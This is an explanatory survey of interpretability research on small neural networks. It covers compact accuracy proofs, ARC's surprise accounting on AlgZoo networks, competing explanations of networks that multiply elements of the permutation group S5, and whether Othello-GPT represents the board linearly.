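The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guaranteed accuracy falls because shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with worst-case assumptions. Some of the most simplified proofs guaranteed only about 28% accuracy, and others guaranteed almost nothing.

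The proofs in the last two rows use the same explanation, but one gives a bound twice as high for about the same amount of computation. When two terms in a calculation depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately can assume two different values for that number. The better proof rearranges the terms to limit this problem. A low bound is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from a poorly constructed proof. Wu and colleagues likewise treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a poor one as only weak evidence against it.

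There is also some evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs that replaced the attention table with a single list. The bounds were generally tighter for networks in which this replacement was more accurate, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations, values the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

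The main obstacle is the way small errors combine. The attention table is the product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table works well, but approximating each matrix separately leaves several small errors, and the proof must allow for their worst possible combination. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes it useless. In practice the errors don't combine this badly, but Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of why, and they suspect that often there isn't one. Larger networks have many more steps in which errors could combine. As one remedy, Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees.

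### A bound for a ReLU layer

Yip and colleagues applied this approach to their account of the pizza network's ReLU layer, in which the neurons act as thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and the curve sets the height.

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within a rectangle the height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum errors gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. The verifier therefore doesn't have to run the network on all 3,481 sums, and its work grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of sums. A further allowance covers output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

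For the four key frequencies of Yip and colleagues' main network, the guaranteed limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. By checking every input, they found that the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but the team could not find a quick way to account for this.

An error limit below 100% counts as non-vacuous, which is not a demanding standard. In a wider test on 100 networks, a naive calculation gave a limit of 85%. Where the measured errors were small, the integration account reduced the typical limit to 40%, and this improvement is better evidence for the account than a limit below 100%. The limits cover only the absolute-value half of ReLU, since the other half is linear and easy to summarise. They also apply to the layer's error, not the network's accuracy,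 so an error within the limit could still change the network's answer.

### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stricter standard, under which fully explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs. Unlike a compact proof, the estimate doesn't have to be a guaranteed bound. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

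ARC judges these estimates partly by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. If a check had an even chance of failing, passing it adds one bit. If two numbers agree to one part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, that adds about 11 bits. The total also includes any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which roughly measures how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

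The worked example has 10 weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and picks the position of the second largest, which here is just the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, whose two neurons finish with

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

When the input is 3 followed by 5, the neurons' activations are 2 and 0. The output weights subtract these values in each order, giving logits of 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

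The difference between the trained network's two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, a₀ and a₁ are unequal, but in a direction that can't cause a mistake. The other two regions contain the cases where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, and there a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048. The network should therefore fail only when x₀ and x₁ are extremely close. ARC calculates that this happens about 1 in 13,000 times, which is very close to the measured error rate.

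ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC concludes that it fully understands this network. This conclusion depends partly on judgement, because ARC does not calculate the bits of optimisation separately and says only that 40 is a plausible match.

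The next network has 32 weights and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. They think they more or less understand this network, though they are less confident than they were about the previous one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

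ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 neurons approximately track the largest number so far, or the largest with one recent number left out. If the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, and 11 of the 16 remain largely unexplained. A hand-built network can therefore be more accurate than a trained one without explaining how the trained one works.

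Keane, a reader of the post, found that setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raises accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from the smaller numbers interfering. Removing almost any neuron does serious damage. Keane also showed that the calculation is a series of linear steps once one knows which neurons are active at each point. Another reader closely fitted the activity of four neurons using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, but had not examined ten of the others. Neither reader had produced the accuracy estimate that ARC wants.

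ARC's open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat, since running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's main research goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*, is to outperform it. A method could outperform sampling without giving people an explanation they can follow, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

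The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The MLP in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 300 times as many weights as the whole 432-weight network, but one type of formula describes most of the MLP's neurons. The smaller network's neurons have to be explained almost one by one.

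## What do networks trained on group multiplication compute?

Three research teams have given different explanations of the same kind of network, which multiplies elements of a group, most often S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. The first two teams supported their explanations with several kinds of evidence, including interventions, yet the explanations seemed to conflict. The third team found a more detailed explanation that implies the main observations of both. It also repeated the second team's interventions on networks that could not work as the second team described, and the results still seemed to support the second team's explanation.

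The networks are simpler than transformers. Each takes two group elements, a and b, passes them through one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and scores every element c as a possible answer. The network for S5, a group with 120 elements, has 128 neurons. Three lists of 120 numbers describe each neuron completely: an input value for each a, an input value for each b, and an output weight for each c. The neuron's pre-activation is the sum of its two input values. The teams disagreed about the pattern behind these lists.

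### Permutations and irreps

A permutation can be pictured as an instruction for moving cards between numbered places. The product ab means doing b first, then a. If b moves the card in place 5 to place 3, and a moves the card in place 3 to place 1, then ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

Any permutation can be written as a matrix, a square grid of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the permutation moves the card in place j to place i, and 0 otherwise. The table gives three examples with three cards.

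| Permutation | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: swap places 1 and 2 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| b: swap places 1 and 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| ab: do b, then a | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

Multiplying the first matrix by the second gives the third. A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements.

This representation has a redundant part, because no permutation changes a list of three equal numbers. Removing that part leaves 2×2 matrices. The three coordinate axes, viewed along the diagonal between them, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the six permutations become the triangle's six symmetries. No smaller representation can be split off from these matrices, so they form an irreducible representation, or irrep.

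S5 has seven irreps, and two of them matter most here. The sign irrep assigns +1 to a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard irrep comes from five cards the way the triangle comes from three. Its 4×4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

Modular addition fits the same scheme. Its main irreps are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency. The clock algorithm's identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b) are the rule for multiplying two rotation matrices.

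### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock algorithm to every finite group. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a in some irrep, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)).

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's main diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab, because c⁻¹ then cancels ab. For the standard irrep of S5, the score equals the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, an answer that is wrong by a single swap scores 2, and every other answer scores less than 2.

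Four kinds of evidence supported this, mainly from one network trained on 40% of the S5 multiplication table. First, the network's logits correlated with the scores predicted from the standard irrep (0.767) and the sign irrep (0.509), but not with those from any other irrep. Together, the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The second concerned the input and output weights. Entries from the matrices of the same two irreps accounted for almost all of the input weights and about 94% of the output weights.

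The third kind of evidence came from the hidden layer. Seven neurons used only the sign irrep, 119 used only the standard irrep, and two never activated. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost perfectly by combining neurons. But ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard-irrep neurons, compared with about 77% for ρ(a) and ρ(b) together.

The fourth was ablation. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts made no difference.

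As with the first account of modular addition, the weak point was the multiplication. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could explain it fully. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

whenever s and t are each +1 or −1, so four neurons are enough. They expected something similar to happen with larger matrices but did not show it.

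Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks of two designs on seven groups and found irreps in every case. Which irreps a network used, and how many, varied with the random seed. Among 50 networks trained on S5, most used two, usually the sign and standard irreps. They concluded that networks learn solutions from a shared family, but that which solution a network learns is somewhat arbitrary. S5 also has a second four-dimensional irrep, the standard one multiplied by the sign. It puzzled them that networks learned this irrep much less often than the standard one, even though it gives better performance for the same total size of weights.

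### Neurons that detect cosets

The second explanation came from Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on S6, the 720 permutations of six objects. When they plotted one neuron's input values, the values clustered around a few numbers, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

To check whether this was common, they scored each neuron against every subgroup (156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6). The score is the variance of the neuron's input values within each coset, summed over the cosets and divided by the overall variance. It is 0 if the values are constant on every coset, and 1 if the only coset is the whole group. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup. That threshold is lenient, but the vast majority of those neurons scored below one in a million. Removing the neurons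 that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two were still 98% and 99% accurate.

The typical subgroup in S5 consists of the 24 permutations that leave one chosen card where it is. Its cosets sort all 120 permutations by where the card in a given place goes, or by where the card that ends up in a given place came from. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron with five values, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, that detects whether ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

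| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a, if a moves a card from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value for b, if b moves the card in place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b moves the card in place 5 to place 4, and a moves the card in place 4 to place 1. The values are 2 and −2, which cancel. The same happens in every column, so the pre-activation is zero exactly when ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

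If b moves the card to place 4 but a fills place 1 with the card from place 2, both values are 2. The neuron's activation is then 4, which means that the card does not move from place 5 to place 1. The output weights lower the logits of all 24 permutations that make this move, relative to the rest.

The neuron can output zero whether or not ab makes the move. For example, if b moves the card to place 2 and a fills place 1 from place 4, ab doesn't make the move, but the pre-activation is −4 and ReLU turns it into zero. Of the 25 combinations of columns, five give a pre-activation of zero, ten a positive one and ten a negative one. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active for the ten negative combinations, and the two activations add up to the absolute value of the pre-activation.

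There are 25 questions of whether a permutation sends a given starting place to a given destination, and their answers together identify the permutation. Most networks also had neurons for other subgroups. Every network had at least two neurons that tracked the sign, which divides the permutations into two cosets, the even and the odd.

### Why the evidence fitted both explanations

Stander and colleagues reviewed each piece of evidence from Chughtai and colleagues and argued that most of it fits their own explanation equally well. The ablation results fit both explanations because the weights that carry an irrep are the same ones that respond to cosets.

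The match between the logits and the traces is also consistent with a network that uses cosets. Take the cosets of the kind "moves the card in place j to place i". ab and c share one of these cosets for each card that they move to the same place, and the number they share equals the trace plus 1. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce logits that look like traces, without multiplying any matrices.

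Stander and colleagues could not replicate the claims about the inner steps. Except for the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the weights serve as a table of irrep matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies such matrices. They did find that weights and activations concentrated on particular irreps, but regarded this as a by-product of the cosets.

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as finding a matrix. The permutation matrix of ab has a 1 in row 1, column 5 exactly when ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1, which is what the neuron in the example detects. A weighted combination of enough coset neurons can therefore reproduce this matrix, and from it the standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues could then recover ρ(ab) from the activations even if no part of the network had multiplied ρ(a) by ρ(b).

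Stander and colleagues also pointed to findings that matrix multiplication does not predict. The main one is that the neurons have so few distinct values. Another is that output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons detecting the same coset, but about zero between neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, though these often shared an irrep.

Earlier work had found hints of cosets. Power and colleagues saw them in output weights in 2022. In an appendix, Chughtai and colleagues plotted the input weights of their main network and found clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but they thought it was hard to say whether this meant anything.

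### Interventions that other algorithms also pass

Stander and colleagues knew that several theories can fit the same observations, so they tested theirs by changing the network. They predicted that

- swapping the two lists of input values would ruin the network, because one sorts permutations by left cosets and the other by right cosets;
- reversing the sign of both lists would do no harm, because values that cancelled would still cancel, but reversing only one would be disastrous;
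- replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because it removes the ambiguity of silent neurons;
- adding random noise with a positive average to the pre-activations would do more damage than noise with a negative average, because zero is the threshold that marks membership of a coset.

All these predictions were correct. Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups that the coset algorithm could use. The "approximate cosets" proposed for modular addition are not cosets of a subgroup.

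| Intervention | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Mod 53: accuracy | Mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.0000020 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the input lists | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.0000020 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign for a only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 0.0000000000004 | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise averaging +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
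| Noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The modular-addition networks had a higher loss before the interventions because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time. But each intervention changed the results in the same direction as on S5, so someone who believed that these networks used cosets could have become more confident after running the whole series.

The tests fail to separate the two algorithms because they check for features that both share. In both kinds of network, as in the pizza networks, only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes to the answer. Two of the predictions test only for this feature, since reversing both signs leaves the absolute value unchanged and replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the useful part. Swapping the input lists, or reversing the sign of only one, disrupts any network whose neurons depend on how a's value combines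 with b's. For S5, the swap should fail under any algorithm, because ab and ba are usually different permutations.

These interventions could have refuted the coset explanation but didn't. That is only weak support for it, because the results also fit at least one quite different algorithm. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe such tests as potentially strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. An intervention would support cosets in particular only if the rival explanations predicted different results for it.

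### Five vectors

Wu and colleagues objected mainly that the coset explanation is not specific enough. Many different sets of values would cancel on the right coset, and some would make poor neurons. If two places in the example had the same value, the neuron would also be inactive for many permutations outside the coset. The explanation constrains the output weights almost as little, requiring only that they be lower on the coset than elsewhere. It also omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit, although Wu and colleagues found it to be large.

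Wu and colleagues' own explanation starts from the five evenly spaced vectors that the standard irrep rearranges. They call any set of vectors that an irrep's matrices only rearrange a ρ-set. The ρ-set they extracted from the weights formed the corners of a tetrahedron in a network trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron in one trained on A5, the 60 even permutations in S5.

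For S5, a complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of the five vectors, or 25 in all. (Real networks often have several neurons that share the work of one.) All 25 use the same direction in space. Measuring how far each of the five vectors extends in that direction gives five numbers, which we can call labels. Suppose the labels of places 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron for the move from place j to place i then computes

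ReLU(label of the place from which a fills place i − label of the place to which b moves card j)

For i = 1 and j = 5, this is the neuron in the earlier table. Its output weight is −1 for every c that makes the move and +¼ for every other c. These weights are the negatives of the cosines between the five vectors, since the cosine is 1 between a vector and itself and −¼ between two different vectors.

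What this adds to the coset explanation is mostly about how the neurons fit together. Because all 25 share the same labels, we can work out their combined effect. Any candidate c can be written as "do b, then an extra rearrangement t, then do a", and the right answer is the one for which t does nothing. Adding up the 25 contributions gives c the score

10 − 1.25 × (the total increase in label over all cards that t moves to a place with a higher label)

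The right answer scores 10. If t swaps places 1 and 2, the card from place 2 rises from label 2 to label 4, and the score is 7.5. If t swaps places 1 and 5, one card rises by 8 and the score is 0. When the labels are all different, any rearrangement that moves a card must raise at least one card, so every wrong answer scores less than 10.

The score depends only on t, so every pair of inputs produces the same 120 scores, assigned to different candidates. The margin of the right answer is therefore always the same. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The pizza algorithm lacks it because its margin on a single circle depends on a − b.

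The formula may also explain why traces matched the logits only partly. The trace gives the same score to every answer that is one swap away from the correct one, whereas the formula's score depends on which two labels are swapped.

Both earlier observations follow from this picture. The label of a moved vector is a weighted sum of the entries of the irrep's matrix, so each list of input values belongs to a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The label also depends only on which of the five vectors the permutation moves to or from, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

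A list of values can be constant on cosets without belonging to a single irrep, and vice versa. The values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 are constant on the same cosets as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, but they don't add up to zero, so they include a constant part that belongs to a different irrep. The trace of the standard irrep belongs to one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only for the permutation that moves nothing, so it can't be constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a list of values with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

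The size of these sets may explain the puzzle of the two four-dimensional irreps. The smallest set for the standard irrep has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the standard irrep multiplied by the sign has ten vectors and needs 100. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the irreps of S5 from smallest to largest minimum set also ranks them from most to least often learned. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

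For one of the five-dimensional irreps, the smallest set has 12 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 144 neurons. But some of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned this irrep with only 128, so they presumably used an incomplete circuit.

### Proofs on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a compact proof of accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on S5. An ideal network that follows the explanation exactly has the same margin for every input, so the verifier can run it once to find the margin, then compare that margin with the real network's possible error on each input. They wrote a similar verifier for the coset explanation.

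| Basis of the proof | Networks | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 100 | 100% |
| ρ-sets | All 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets | The 55% that fit the explanation | 91.7% |
| Cosets | All tested | 0% |

Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The saving is modest, and it doesn't count the time needed to find the irreps and vectors. The software that found them did not group the vectors reliably, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the result that gave the best bound. This is fair because every such bound is valid.

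The average guarantee was 50.4% because about half of the networks had a guarantee near 100% and about half had a guarantee of zero. The 55% of networks that fit the explanation had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for practically the whole overall average. Intervention also provides direct evidence for the explanation in these networks, because replacing all their weights with the ideal ones lowered the loss in every case. This intervention is much more specific than reversing signs.

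Wu and colleagues found two ways in which many of the networks with poor bounds depart from the explanation. In some, the neurons do not all use the same direction, so they do not share one set of labels, and their contributions do not combine into a score that depends only on t. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training found a worse solution. Others lack neurons for some of the pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum, much as the neurons of a pizza network approximate an integral.

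All 100 networks had neurons that each used one irrep and were constant on cosets, so these two properties alone could not show that nearly half of the networks worked differently from the rest. Wu and colleagues looked for the exceptions because of the failed proofs.

The failure of the coset proof doesn't show that the coset explanation is false, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. In the example they plot, the ideal coset network had a positive margin, but the possible error was larger. They also trained networks without the bias that the explanation omits, and still got no bound above zero.

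The ρ-set explanation also works less well for other groups, failing to describe 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5. Missing pairs were more common when the set of vectors was large compared with the group.

### Why training finds irreps

None of this explains why training leads to irreps at all. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues extended their earlier theory of modular addition to all finite groups.

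They describe each of a neuron's three lists by how strongly it uses each entry of each irrep's matrix. For an irrep with four rows and columns, this gives 16 coefficients, which form a matrix. The theorem is that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, training drives a neuron's coefficients to zero for all but one irrep and its complex conjugate (for S5 these are the same). The remaining coefficient matrices become rank one, meaning each is a column times a row. The output list's matrix is the product of the matrices for b and a, up to a positive factor.

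Wu and colleagues had observed the same rank-one form and the same product rule in trained networks. The rank-one form allows a list to be read as the position of a moved vector along a direction, because the row and the column supply the vector and the direction.

The proof treats training as increasing a quantity that measures how well the three lists work together. Training could stop at many points. He and colleagues show that, apart from the points with one irrep and rank one, most of these points still have a direction in which the quantity increases. A neuron could reach the rest only from starting weights that have zero probability.

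The theorem assumes a setup that differs in several ways from the networks the three teams studied. The neurons square their pre-activations instead of applying ReLU. Training uses the whole multiplication table, so the theory does not cover generalisation to unseen products or grokking. Training also has two stages. The shape of each list changes first while its size stays fixed, and the sizes of the neurons' contributions grow later. Finally, the theorem uses a simplified loss that is accurate while the logits are small. He and colleagues prove that training with the simplified loss stays close to training with the real one for a limited time, but the theorem describes where training with the simplified loss ends up after unlimited time.

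The proof that the finished network gets every answer right covers only some of the groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, such as addition with an odd modulus. For other groups, the evidence comes from experiments, including one in which the network reached 100% accuracy on a group of 21 elements.

Their results on which irreps appear differ from those of Chughtai and colleagues. In wide networks trained on S4, higher-dimensional irreps took up a larger share of the neurons, because random starting weights contain more of them. In Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks, the one-dimensional sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The two studies measured different things, since one counted neurons and the other counted networks. The S5 networks may also have been more limited by a shortage of neurons,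 because a complete ρ-set circuit for a large irrep needs so many.

The theorem supports the explanation's claim about irreps, but it doesn't imply cosets. It allows a neuron's row and column to be almost any vectors, whereas in the S5 networks that fit the explanation they cluster tightly around a few, and different neurons share a direction. Wu and colleagues suggest that neurons share a direction because this gives every input the same margin, which Morwani and colleagues had proved to be a feature of the networks with the largest possible margin. This argument is heuristic, and it doesn't explain why ReLU networks settle on a small set of vectors when a theory of squaring networks permits a continuous range.

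## Does a network trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

Researchers can use Othello to ask whether a network that has seen only move lists keeps track of the board. This question is narrower than those in the disputes over clocks, pizzas and cosets, which are about the procedures networks use. Researchers can check the answer square by square, because they can work out the real board from the moves.

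### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and Black goes first. Letters label the rows and numbers label the columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4.

A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move must pass.

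Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White replies with C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4, so D4 turns white. Black now holds C5, D5 and E5, White holds C4, D4 and E4, and Black's legal moves are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3.

The occupied squares are easy to work out from the move list, because a played square never becomes empty again. The discs' colours are harder to work out, since a disc can change colour many times and a move can flip discs several squares away.

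### Training on move lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) published the first study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 numbers per position to predict the next move in an Othello game. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours or that a board existed. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

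In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Judging the network only by its top-ranked move, however, makes it look better at avoiding illegal moves than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the original network gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

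### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations after a given layer. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations. Their nonlinear probe added a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

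| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because a powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the board state on its own. If the nonlinear probe had done this, it should also have done well on the untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves.

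To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified a single square differently, then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the board with that square changed. They got the best results by repeating the adjustment in five successive layers. In one example they plot, the layer after the first adjustment restored the square's original colour.

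In the position after C5 and C4, changing D5 from black to white should leave Black with only two legal moves, C3 and E3, because B3, D3 and F3 all depend on a black disc on D5. The score for such an edit is the number of illegal moves among the network's top two moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect and the network ranked B3 and D3 highest, that would count as four errors.

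Across 1,000 positions from legal play, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence because the network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from examples. Something in its activations represents the board, and later steps use it to compute legal moves.

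Li and colleagues also drew a conclusion about format that did not hold up. Because linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well, they wrote that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, who had led the 2023 analysis of modular addition, doubted that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the question as open at the time. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colours from a simpler linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the 2022 team, thought the representation was nonlinear.

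The first clue was a neuron in layer 5 of the original network. On odd-numbered moves it seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. From the point of view of the player about to move, the neuron was responding to the same arrangement each time.

Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network can therefore use one set of rules to predict moves for both players if it labels discs "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

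To see how this affects a black/white probe, suppose the network stores the state of D5 as a single number, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The table shows the state of D5 during four short games.

| Moves so far | Next to play | Disc on D5 | Label | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| C5 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| C5, C4 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
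| C5, C6, C7 | White | White | Mine | +1 |

D5 stays black after White replies C4, but the stored number changes sign because it is now Black's turn. Each number occurs once with a white disc and once with a black one, so colour can't be determined from the number alone. Adding a second number for whose turn it is wouldn't help a linear probe. D5 is black when "Black is to play" and "the disc is mine" are both true or both false, and no weighted sum of two numbers can express this. A small nonlinear probe can, and Nanda guessed that the 2022 probe had learned to do so.

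In September 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg published the full study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, for which they trained new probes on the same network. In the best layer, linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty got 75.0% of them right, and nonlinear probes got 98.7%. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty got 99.6%, so changing the labels removed the need for a nonlinear probe.

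It also made editing much simpler. A linear probe has a direction, which is a list of 512 numbers, for each state of each square. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the direction for the new state by a constant and added it to the activations at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test cases, scored as before.

| Edit | No intervention | Nonlinear method of 2022 | Adding one direction |
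|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This test was more demanding than measuring the probe's accuracy. The 2022 method searched for any change to the activations that would produce the desired probe output, which can result in activations unlike any that occur naturally. Adding a fixed direction has almost none of that flexibility, so it works only if the later layers use the direction in roughly the same way as the probe.

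Consistent with this, some of the network's attention heads attended only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves, so their patterns alternated along the move list. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this information too, although the edit was less precise than the others.

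### Where the network uses the board

A probe can read the board in places where the network no longer uses it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks of one to eight layers and found the same contrast between labels. In their eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three, while probes for "black" and "white" never exceeded 75.8%.

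Hazineh and colleagues then edited one layer at a time. From a given position, they considered two possible next moves, A and B. They changed the network's activations after move B so that the linear probe would decode the board produced by move A. If the network uses the board at that layer, the edit should make its logits resemble those it gives after move A. They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

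The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. This is probably because the network has already computed its moves from the board in the middle layers, so later changes to the board come too late. Li and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why editing only the deepest layers had little effect.

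The smallest one-layer network, with a single attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of deeper networks. Yet changing the board encoded in those activations did not change the network's moves as predicted. This is not very surprising, because legality depends on combinations of squares, and only the weighted sums that produce the logits come after the single layer. A network with four layers and one head did use the board.

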